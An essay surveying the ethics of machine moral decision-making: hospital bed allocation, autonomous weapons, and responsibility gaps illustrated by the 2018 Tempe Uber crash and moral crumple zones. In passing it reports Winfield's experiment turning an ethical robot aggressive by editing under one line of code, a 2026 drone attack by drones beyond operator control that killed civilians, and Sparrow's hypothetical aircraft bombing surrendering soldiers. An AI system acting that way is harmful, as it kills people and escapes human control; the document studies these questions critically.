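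The philosopher Fabio Fossa, writing with Poulsen and colleagues, thinks Corti is the wrong example because it isn't autonomous. If a task takes moral judgment when a person does it, automating the whole task hands that judgment to the machine too. Corti would have a moral role if it replaced the operators and dispatched the ambulances itself. A society could forbid this kind of automation, but Fossa thinks it would be naive to expect purely moral considerations to settle the matter.

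Inevitability is a weak reason to let machines make moral decisions. Formosa and Ryan concede that an outcome isn't good just because it is inevitable, and the roboticist Alan Winfield, another of the eight, denies that machines that reason explicitly about ethics are inevitable. But Fossa is still right that if people automate a task that includes moral choices, the machine will make those choices, well or badly.

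Another reason for giving robots morals is to stop them from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that engineers have always handled dangerous machines without giving them morals. Elevator doors have sensors, lawn mowers have guards, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centers. A robot designed to prevent injuries is a safe robot, and calling it "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend restricting where a robot works when it is too complex for its designers to foresee everything it might do. For example, the designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, may not know its next move, but the program can't hurt anyone because it acts only on a Go board.

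Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of situation in which safety isn't enough. A robot that would never push anyone into a river might still have to decide whether to rescue someone who fell in. A robot might have to put one person's safety ahead of another's. Or safety might conflict with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. They also doubt that restricting the machine will always work. Robbins later suggested keeping self-driving cars in closed zones without pedestrians or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan answer that everyone outside the zones would still be in danger from human drivers, who are more dangerous than self-driving cars, and that one car could still break down in front of another inside a zone.

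They are right that safety features can't settle every case. If two patients need the only intensive care bed, no sensor can supply another, so someone or something has to rank them. But Formosa and Ryan say a machine should make the choice only if leaving it to people is impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. A car about to crash easily meets this condition. Dr. Goodwill has time to read two records, so the bed program meets it only if her involvement counts as inefficient. An understaffed hospital could say that about almost any decision, so the condition rules out very few machine decisions unless someone limits what counts as inefficient.

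### Trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists expect the public to trust robots more if the robots have morals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what people would be trusting: the algorithm, its designer or the process of development. An algorithm needs to be open to scrutiny, a designer needs a code of conduct, and a process needs standards and certification. None of these requires a robot that reasons about ethics. They also find it inconsistent to say that robots need morals because robots are unpredictable and then expect people to trust them.

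Formosa and Ryan mostly give up this reason. An ordinary bomb is easy to predict, whereas a weapon that holds back when it detects a child is harder to predict but acts on a principle people can understand. Adding ethics might therefore reduce one sort of trust and increase another, and they conclude that trust doesn't count for or against artificial moral agents in general. Winfield wants an elderly person to be able to ask her care robot what it would do if she fell, and get a plain answer. He thinks she might come to trust a robot that behaved as she expected, but doubts that this trust would have much to do with the robot's ethics.

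A robot with morals could also refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. For example, a woman who has had a few drinks might need her car to escape a violent partner, but the car won't start because it detects alcohol on her breath. Formosa and Ryan reply that this example counts against the simple lock, which can't consider her reasons. Their reply is fair, but Winfield raises a more serious problem in the joint paper by Poulsen and colleagues. In an experiment, he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code. If a few lines of code hold all of a robot's ethical rules, anyone who gains access to them can reverse its behavior.

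### Better than people?

The most ambitious reason for letting machines make moral decisions is that they would be better at morality than people are. The computer scientist James Gips suggested in 1994 that a robot could live as a moral saint, which few people do. It would be impartial and consistent, and would never get tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that "better" assumes a known standard of moral truth, and philosophers have not agreed on one. They add that moral judgment may need emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them.

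Formosa and Ryan argue that a machine can do better without any such standard. A driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct, while a car might have time to take moral considerations into account. They think a machine could work well without emotions even if people can't. They take the loss of skill seriously, but think it would be perverse to refuse better decisions so that people can go on making worse ones. Their car example proves less than they suggest, because taking moral considerations into account helps only if the car weighs them sensibly. A car that carefully applies a bad rule may do worse than a driver acting on instinct.

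Susan and Michael Anderson, who have developed a robot for elder care, agree with Gips that people are poor moral reasoners. But in Poulsen and colleagues' paper, to which they contributed, they would let a machine act alone only where there is a consensus about the right behavior. That would rule out the bed program, since Scully, Goldberg and Sade gave three different answers about who should get the bed. The philosopher Erica Neely objects in the same paper that nobody makes people wait for an established set of moral principles before they act. That is true, but people often have no alternative, while a hospital can leave the disputed cases to Dr. Goodwill.

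The last of the six reasons is that building moral machines would teach people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it would teach little, because people's moral judgments depend on emotion, circumstance and evolutionary history more than on the ethical theories that programmers would use. Formosa and Ryan cite the Andersons' MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas. The Andersons say it extracted from experts' judgments a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. This is a good reason for research, but researchers can learn about ethics from a machine that is never used outside the laboratory.

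Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would allow that research. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, to protect the public while academics study the issues. In 2019 Winfield called this premature, because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed and nobody had begun to develop such machines commercially. He wanted public consultation and stricter regulation if they ever became practical.

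Winfield's objection is now out of date, since companies sell language models that will argue about a moral dilemma with anyone who asks. The moratorium has also become harder to apply, because it would now mean withdrawing general-purpose products that people mostly use for other things. Because it targets robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills," a company could escape it by dropping the claim and selling the same machine. Regulating the decisions that people hand over to machines would make more sense.

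### A machine that reasons well and feels nothing

*Moral Agents Unlike Us* (Semler, 2025) sets most of these worries aside by supposing that engineers have built the unfeeling moral agent that Semler thinks is possible. She then argues against Indifference, her name for the principle that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker. The principle has some appeal because a patient has no moral reason to insist on one human doctor over another who is equally competent, and it isn't obvious why an equally competent machine should be different.

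Semler develops the argument in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), using two cases. In one, Mel's car has broken down, and a mechanic must decide whether to move her up the queue because she is rushing home to a sick cat. In the other, Eleanor is a front-line soldier, and her commander must decide whether to send her on an operation that might kill her. Semler thinks it doesn't matter whether Mel's mechanic is a person or a machine, as long as Mel gets a fair hearing, but that it does matter who commands Eleanor, even if a machine would consider all the same factors.

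She explains this with two asymmetries. The *moral status asymmetry* is that a human moral agent is also a moral patient and the machine isn't, so a machine commander could wrong Eleanor but she could not wrong it. Semler accepts the strange consequences that the machine would have to sacrifice itself to spare a person even a minor violation of rights, and that people could permissibly punish it for something it hadn't done. The *affective asymmetry* is that people feel emotions, while the machine has at most their cognitive side. It would know that broken promises upset people and count this as a reason to keep its own, but it would never feel guilty about breaking one.

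Semler assumes without argument that only conscious beings can be moral patients. But philosophers who reject this assumption can still accept the affective asymmetry, which much of the following argument depends on.

The asymmetries limit the relationships that people can have with a machine. Soldiers in a unit rely on mutual respect and a feeling of being in it together, and a machine can't return that feeling. To the objection that people have relationships with children and animals, whose obligations also differ from their own, Semler replies that inequality changes what kind of relationship is possible. For example, a parent may take away a child's phone, but not the other way around. Some users of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, say they love it while knowing that it feels nothing. Semler accepts that their love is real and that the chatbot may do them good, but compares the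 relationship to a fan's attachment to a celebrity.

The asymmetries also limit how people can hold a machine responsible. Semler's machine would be responsible for its actions, but it could not respond to blame as people do. She compares it to a company that has spilled oil in the ocean. The company can pay damages and review its safety procedures, and some philosophers think such responses can include everything that matters about guilt. Semler thinks people also want someone to feel bad about the spill. A machine that sent Eleanor to her death for no good reason could admit its mistake and accept reprogramming, but it would not have to live with what it had done.

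People do want this, but Semler also needs to show that the want deserves weight. Her case is plausible for the commander, because part of treating a soldier's life as valuable is finding it hard to risk. Yet some human commanders could send Eleanor to her death without finding it hard. By Semler's reasoning, they would lack much of what makes a human commander preferable. So her argument mostly favors commanders who find such decisions hard, and being human is only rough evidence that a commander does.

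### What this means for the last bed

Semler thinks the importance of having a human doctor depends on the case. A patient could plausibly be indifferent between a human and a machine for a single appointment or a screening. In long-term treatment, a patient may reasonably want a doctor who relates to them emotionally and feels how serious their situation is, even if the medical advice would be the same.

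The reason for having a person decide gets stronger as the possible loss gets worse. When whoever loses the bed will only wait a few days, the decision resembles the mechanic's, especially since Dr. Goodwill may never have met either patient. Suarez needs his language barrier and lack of sick leave taken into account, and Semler's imaginary machine could do that. But if whoever lost the bed would probably die, Suarez's family might want to face the person who chose Webster, and a promise to adjust the program would be a poor substitute.

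Semler notes that artificial jurors might be more impartial than people, but that a jury is supposed to consist of the defendant's peers. She draws on the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that it matters whether those who make certain decisions are subject to the same rules. A juror could one day be a defendant, but a machine that can't suffer punishment could not become one in the same way. Similarly, Dr. Goodwill, unlike the program, might one day need an intensive care bed and be subject to the rule she applies to Suarez.

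Semler says she has argued only for a reason to prefer a human decision, and other reasons can outweigh it. Her argument therefore doesn't give Suarez a *right* to one. Semler also assumes throughout that the human and the program decide equally well. If the program's choices saved one more patient in every hundred, the hospital would have to decide whether having a decision-maker who feels something is worth the extra deaths, and it couldn't use her argument to compare the two.

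Semler has a separate objection to using present systems, which she doesn't regard as moral agents. If a manager fires Fabiana unfairly, the manager wrongs her. If software fires her, she loses the same job, but the firing is mere behavior, and any wrong was done by the people who chose to use the software. Semler thinks this compromises the victim's status when the stakes are high. She allows delegation when the stakes are low, or when the person affected agrees to it, as Fabiana might if she cared only about compensation. Her employer can't agree on her behalf. The hospital could apply this by asking both patients in advance whether they object to a machine deciding, and leaving the decision to Dr. Goodwill if either does.

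### Is it speciesism?

Preferring a human decision-maker simply because she is human would be speciesism, which means favoring one's own species without good reason. Semler denies that she does this, and her argument depends on consciousness rather than species. An alien who could feel guilt and suffer wrongs would meet her requirements for a commander, but one of Véliz's moral zombies would not, even with a human body, because it has no feelings.

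A critic could say that she has only replaced one prejudice with another by favoring the conscious over the non-conscious. But speciesism is objectionable mainly because it ignores the interests of animals that can suffer. Passing over a machine that feels nothing and has no interests doesn't harm it, provided that Semler is right about moral patients. This reply doesn't address the people whom the decision affects, however. A patient who dies because the hospital preferred a less competent human could complain that the hospital sacrificed his interests just to have the decision made by someone with feelings.

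### Killing in war

Semler thinks society can reasonably prohibit AI systems from making the decisions involved in autonomous weapons, because the stakes are so high for the victims. Other critics of these weapons appeal to dignity. According to Formosa and Ryan, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that letting robots decide to kill expresses disrespect for the enemy's humanity.

One way to spell out the argument is as follows. Enemy soldiers are still people, so killing one of them needs a justification. Whoever kills a person should therefore recognize the target as a person and judge that the killing is justified. A machine that matches sensor readings to a target profile does neither. Its victim dies without anyone having judged that he should, even if a human soldier would also have fired. If this is right, better accuracy wouldn't help, because the wrong doesn't consist in hitting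 the wrong people. (Sparrow also has a separate argument, about who would be responsible for such a weapon's crimes.)

One objection is that armies already kill people without recognizing them. Artillery crews often can't see whom they hit, and landmines can't recognize anyone. A defender of the argument can reply that someone chose the artillery's target, and that landmines are objectionable because they can't recognize their victims. A harder objection to answer is that human killers often show no respect either. A human decision makes respect possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a soldier who murders prisoners out of hatred knows they are people and still doesn't respect their dignity.

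The roboticist Ronald Arkin starts from the misconduct of human soldiers. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarize his view, autonomous military robots would not rape or pillage, and engineers would program them to follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In his design, as Formosa and Ryan describe it, the weapon treats the rules of war as constraints and checks each possible action against them. An "ethical adaptor" can tighten the constraints in response to the effects of the weapon's actions. If such robots broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do, refusing to use them would also lead to deaths.

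Evidence about how often robots break the law could test Arkin's prediction, but it could not refute the dignity argument. Someone who accepts both must decide which matters more. A defender of dignity can say that being killed without human judgment is bad enough to outweigh some additional deaths from human error, or that some ways of killing are wrong even if they would reduce the number of deaths. Either position is hard to defend to a civilian near the front, who might reasonably prefer whichever weapon makes fewer mistakes.

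So far, though, there is little sign that Arkin's prediction is coming true. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, argues that the laws of war depend on capacities for judgment that current AI systems lack. After examining eight documented cases from 1988 to 2025, he concludes that no single safeguard is enough. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The drones were beyond their operators' control and used AI to find fuel canisters, which their developers had trained them to target. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded, killing three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett calls the attack the first reported case of lethal autonomous weapons being used against civilians, and thinks treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a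 war crime.

Arkin proposed a weapon with legal constraints built in, and Moffett mentions no such constraints on these drones, so the attack doesn't refute Arkin. But it is a warning against judging autonomous weapons by the best version proposed, because armies can use similar technology without the constraints. Whoever controls a robot can also change its rules, and a commander who wanted a massacre might find that easier than persuading a platoon, since soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders.

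Giving the robot enough independence to refuse would cause a different problem. Bellaby (2021) argues that a genuinely autonomous weapon would reflect critically on what it was doing, which would make its decisions unpredictable and dangerous. An army is unlikely to buy a weapon whose decisions it can't predict.

### Schwarz on responsibility

The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks too much of this debate is about compliance. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (September 2026), she says that work on "responsible AI" in the military is largely about what a system must do to satisfy humanitarian law. But an act can be lawful without being ethical. She traces "responsibility" to a Latin word for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to other people. She thinks this requires treating everyone affected by the use of force as a human being, not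 a data point. She wants people to ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future.

Her question exposes a gap in Arkin's argument. Even if robots broke the law less often in each battle, they could do more harm overall if they made governments readier to fight. Whether they would have that effect is an empirical question that Arkin's comparison between robots and soldiers on the same battlefield can't settle. Schwarz offers less to someone who accepts that a war is already happening and wants fewer civilians to die in it. To that person, compliance with the law matters a great deal, even if it isn't all that ethics requires.

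*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) also separates following rules from exercising judgment, on the grounds that everything leaders in war could do causes harm and leaves some moral burden. This supports Semler's view of Eleanor's commander. If even the right order leaves a burden, a machine could give that order and still leave nobody to bear the burden.

### The Geneva decision

Governments took up the question at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026. They agreed to further talks to develop new rules within two years, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the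 outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse."

The agreement left open whether the rules will be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favored a binding agreement, but countries with the technology were reluctant. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

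The content of the rules will matter as much as whether they are legally binding. A rule requiring autonomous weapons to comply with existing humanitarian law would suit Arkin, since a sufficiently accurate machine could meet it. The dignity argument supports requiring a person to judge each killing, which would exclude even a machine that never made a mistake.

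## Who is responsible when a machine's decision does harm?

If a rule requires a person to judge each killing, someone can answer for it afterward. Without that rule, a machine can do serious harm that no person chose. Some philosophers think there may then be nobody to blame. Others worry more that people will blame the wrong person. A fatal car crash in 2018 is a good test of both worries, because several people contributed to it and had very different amounts of control.

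### The crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what federal investigators reported two months later. Uber's software had failed to recognize the woman as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking that would probably have stopped it in time, but this feature was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the impact. She may have been looking at the touchscreen that monitored the car, but police came to believe she was streaming a television show.

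Volvo built the car, Uber's engineers wrote the driving software, Uber's managers put the car on a public road, and the safety driver monitored it. Uber was therefore both the developer and the deployer.

### Nobody had enough control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the original argument that harm done by a learning machine may be nobody's fault:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in light of them.
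2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns during use can't predict its behavior well enough to control it.
3. So they don't deserve blame for harm that results from what it has learned.

If the machine can't deserve blame either, nobody does.

The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that specifies what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the damage, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

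No manual can specify what a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to plan its route. The rover falls into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gathered on Mars. If the rover uses a neural network, the programmer can't simply read what it has learned and can only test how it behaves. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors, so its maker can't remove them all in advance. For example, an elevator learning the traffic patterns of an office tower might strand an executive on the thirty-fourth floor for half an hour.

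Human supervision won't always help, because some machines work too fast for a supervisor to follow or use more information than the supervisor has. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist would be pointless if a pathologist had to check every result. Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, so people will have to address the responsibility gap in both morality and law.

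The argument is weakest where it infers that people are blameless because they couldn't predict the error. Engineers may be unable to predict a particular error but still know that errors of that kind will happen. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that the machine won't go wrong. But people often deserve blame for taking a risk even if they couldn't foresee exactly how it would turn out, as when a builder leaves a trench uncovered and someone falls in. Nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would misread this woman on that night, but Uber employed safety drivers because it expected the software to fail sometimes. Whether its managers deserve blame depends on whether they took reasonable precautions.

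In the remaining cases, everyone took reasonable care and the machine did harm anyway. Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm, society bears the cost. Anyone troubled by the responsibility gap has to explain why harm done by a learning machine isn't the same kind of bad luck.

### A war crime without a criminal

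In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it has malfunctioned or misidentified them. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when the aircraft does it.

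The programmers of an autonomous weapon should be held responsible for the harm it does if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the army may have accepted that risk. Also, the more a weapon makes its own choices and learns from its own experience, the less those choices can be attributed to its programmers. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after they have grown up and left home.

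Armies would rather hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this works for existing weapons, but it would be unfair if a weapon really chose its own targets, because the commander would be punished for a decision that someone or something else made. He also rules out holding the machine responsible, because he doubts that anyone could punish it.

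Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Killing enemies without anyone being responsible treats them "like vermin," and their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. An army could declare the commander responsible for everything the weapon does, but that would be unfair to the commander. A rule that a human must approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop it as combat speeds up and enemies learn to jam the link between operator and weapon.

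Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who can choose and act for themselves but are too young to be fully responsible. The comparison partly counts against him. If child soldiers massacre a village, few people would excuse the warlord who sent them just because he didn't pick the victims. Sparrow could reply that the warlord is guilty of sending armed children to fight, but not of each murder. Yet if a commander launches a robot knowing that it might bomb surrendering soldiers, that kind of guilt may satisfy the demand that someone answer for the deaths. Sparrow's argument works better when the commander had good reason to trust the weapon.

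Sparrow's argument doesn't excuse anyone in Tempe. Uber's car misidentified a person in the road and didn't choose to hit her for reasons of its own. By Sparrow's own standard, the car was more like an artillery shell, and the people who fire a shell remain responsible for the harm it does.

### Punishment, amends and apology

Sparrow considers how an army might try to punish a robot, such as by docking any wages it earned, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. He thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people had to take seriously. If it later proved innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it and owed it something. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If they did, sending them to war would no longer spare anyone, because losing a robot would be as bad as losing a soldier.

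Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Reprogramming a dangerous robot protects people, which is one purpose of punishment, whether or not the robot suffers. But that does not make reprogramming a punishment, because engineers also protect people when they repair a faulty elevator, and nobody thinks they are punishing it.

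Making amends is easier to arrange. An insurer could pay the victims of a machine's mistakes, and the money would be worth as much to them as money from anyone else. But a wrongdoer who makes amends usually gives something up, and a machine with no use for money loses nothing by paying. In practice, a company pays. Uber settled with the family of the woman in Tempe within two weeks.

A chatbot can already write a good apology that describes what it did, explains why that was wrong and promises not to do it again. But a sincere apology expresses regret, which a machine without feelings doesn't have. The chatbot's promise also means little. Whether the next version behaves better depends mostly on the developer, so victims who want such a promise should get it from the developer.

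How much this matters depends on what responsibility is for. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate over responsibility gaps repeats an older dispute about "reactive attitudes" such as resentment. If holding someone responsible mainly means resenting what they did, a machine that can't understand resentment is a poor target. But if the main aims are to protect people and repair harm, the people who build and run the machine can do most of what is needed.

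### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps and that Matthias and Sparrow concentrate on only one, the gap in blame.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise in a crash like Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone has a good excuse, because nobody could have predicted or prevented the crash |
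| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's actions and reasons to other people | The engineers can't tell the family why the software misread the pedestrian |
| Public accountability | The ability of public bodies to explain their decisions to citizens | Officials who allow the tests rely on a company that keeps its software secret |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfill it | Engineers think only about technical performance, or a safety driver is poorly trained |

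These gaps have different causes, and some are older than AI. Large organizations have long had a "problem of many hands," in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to blame any one of them. Public accountability weakens when a government agency moves decisions from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors.

A remedy for one gap may therefore not close another. Software that produced explanations of its errors would help Uber's engineers talk to the family, but it wouldn't make a manager care more about pedestrians. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on technical or legal fixes alone. They recommend designing machines and people's work together for meaningful human control.

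In Tempe, active responsibility seems to have failed first. Someone at Uber decided to turn off the Volvo's automatic braking and use a person as the backup. There may have been a technical reason, but the decision made the safety driver's attention much more important, and Uber had a duty to plan for moments when it lapsed.

### Is there really a gap?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard thinks there is no culpability gap to fill. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarizes his argument. If we can trace a harm to people who deserve blame, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target either, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand that someone take it. Peter Königs raised a related challenge in the title of a 2022 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?*

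To test this, suppose that nobody in Tempe had been at fault. The software had passed the best available tests, the automatic braking was on, the safety driver was watching the road, and the woman died anyway. Her family might still feel that someone must be to blame, but that feeling wouldn't make anyone guilty. Tigard's position seems right about this case, but it doesn't help with the actual crash, where it is hard to decide how much blame each of several people deserves.

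The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller hold a similar view, and point out that a bridge can collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that we know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people disagree about what it means for AI. This is a good reason to set standards for AI. But uncertainty about the standard doesn't show that nobody fell below it, and disabling the automatic braking on a test car needs a good justification under almost any standard.

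Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. They define it as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it. Their argument, for machines that aren't moral agents themselves, is roughly as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
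2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it to someone.

A responsibility gap would then be a contradiction. The argument succeeds against this definition, but Sparrow doesn't need the definition. He says that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for each death, and that some weapons leave nobody who can. Those claims are consistent, just as it is consistent to say that a safe flight requires a pilot and that a particular plane has none.

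Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive about why people see responsibility gaps that aren't there. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment he hits someone, but he is still to blame because he chose to drive. In the same way, a machine's designers, manufacturers and regulators, whom they call its "enablers," can be indirectly to blame for an accident that happens far away and much later. They also object to Sparrow's comparison between the robot and a human pilot, because a robot that isn't a moral agent is more like a young child, and we don't assume that every harm a child does must be someone's crime.

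They would replace the responsibility gap with a *control gap*. A machine has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. In practice, such a machine exposes people to an unacceptable risk. Its enablers have a duty to close the gap, and they do wrong by leaving it open even if no accident happens.

By this standard, Uber's car had a control gap before it hit anyone, because the software could miss a pedestrian and the Volvo's emergency braking wouldn't stop the car if it did. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close such a gap: make the machine a moral agent, give people meaningful control over it, add safety barriers, or restrict where and how it operates. Uber couldn't have made its car a moral agent, but it could have found a way to keep emergency braking on, or tested the car only where nobody would cross the road.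 This approach is more useful to a company than a theory about whom to blame after a death, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say the limit may be stricter for machines than for people, but they don't say how much stricter.

### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but thinks some of these gaps are good. He focuses on tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. For example, a doctor may be able to save an eighty-year-old or a fifty-year-old, but not both. People can persuade themselves that such a choice isn't tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Handing it over usually moves the burden to another person. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, spare users from seeing traumatic material by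 looking at it themselves. A machine that feels nothing wouldn't carry this burden. Danaher therefore thinks people should sometimes let a reliable machine make a tragic choice and accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

This doesn't apply to Tempe, since braking for a pedestrian isn't a tragic choice. The last intensive care bed is a better example, at least if the patient who doesn't get it might die. If a program gave the bed to Webster, Dr. Goodwill wouldn't have to feel that she had failed Suarez.

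The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision doesn't remove responsibility for it. He argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when the choice itself is agonizing, and that people shouldn't blame anyone for tragic choices.

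This last reply weakens his case for the machine. If Dr. Goodwill deserves no blame for choosing between two equal claims herself, the program would only spare her guilt and other people's unfair accusations. That would benefit a doctor who often makes such choices, but she could get the same relief by flipping Sade's coin. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes the right answer, and thinks machines are more useful when the claims are unequal or there are too many considerations for a person to weigh.

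He also recognizes that companies could call a choice tragic to escape blame for an ordinary bad decision. He wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, and suggests that social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm. His suggestion that an opaque system may sometimes be better because nobody can see how it made the trade-off is harder to accept. Suarez's family might agree that nobody deserves blame and still want to know why he lost the bed. If the hospital had deliberately bought a program that nobody could explain, it would have given up accountability to make its doctors feel better.

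### The moral crumple zone

Demanding that someone always be responsible can also cause injustice. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the tank whose level the operators relied on stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that helped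 start the accident.

Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, so the automation handed more control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. At one point the air met the wings at such an extreme angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the stall by lowering the nose, the warning started again. When an earlier Airbus came out, an aviation expert had promised that it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot." American news reports on the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

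Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she argues that the public blamed them for the whole failure and paid less attention to the people who had designed the controls or put off repairs. She studied a few famous accidents, mostly through official reports and press coverage, so her work shows that this happens but not how often. Operators aren't always blamed. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed a computer error. By the time the public heard about it, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

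In Tempe, the police chief said soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault, and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for charging the company. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

If the driver was watching a television show, she deserved some of the blame. But aviation research had already shown that people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works and then taking over in an emergency. Elish notes that Google changed the direction of its self-driving program because it didn't think it could solve this problem. Uber still relied on a person to monitor the car and take over. The driver could have watched the road, but she couldn't have fixed the software, and she didn't design the job. She was a moral crumple zone even if she was also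 at fault.

### Workers who answer for the machine

Something similar may be happening in offices. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a study by Christine Lee, Min Kyung Lee and Bilge Mutlu, prepared for a November 2026 conference in Osaka. They interviewed sixteen American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems to help them make decisions.

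The researchers found three arrangements. In the first, the AI was an assistant, and a professional such as a doctor still made the decision. In the second, it acted as a manager, producing a schedule or an allocation that workers had to follow unless they could justify an exception. In the third, it was an "arbiter" that might, for example, approve or refuse a loan, and the worker had to explain the outcome to the customer. One finance worker complained that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark." Workers wanted to know what would have changed the result and to have a way to report circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency.

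These workers are accountable for decisions they have little or no authority to make. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers didn't talk to the managers who bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions. But a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, published in July 2026, also found that workers had to defend decisions they hadn't made. When they couldn't keep learning from the people they dealt with, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the machine's answer.

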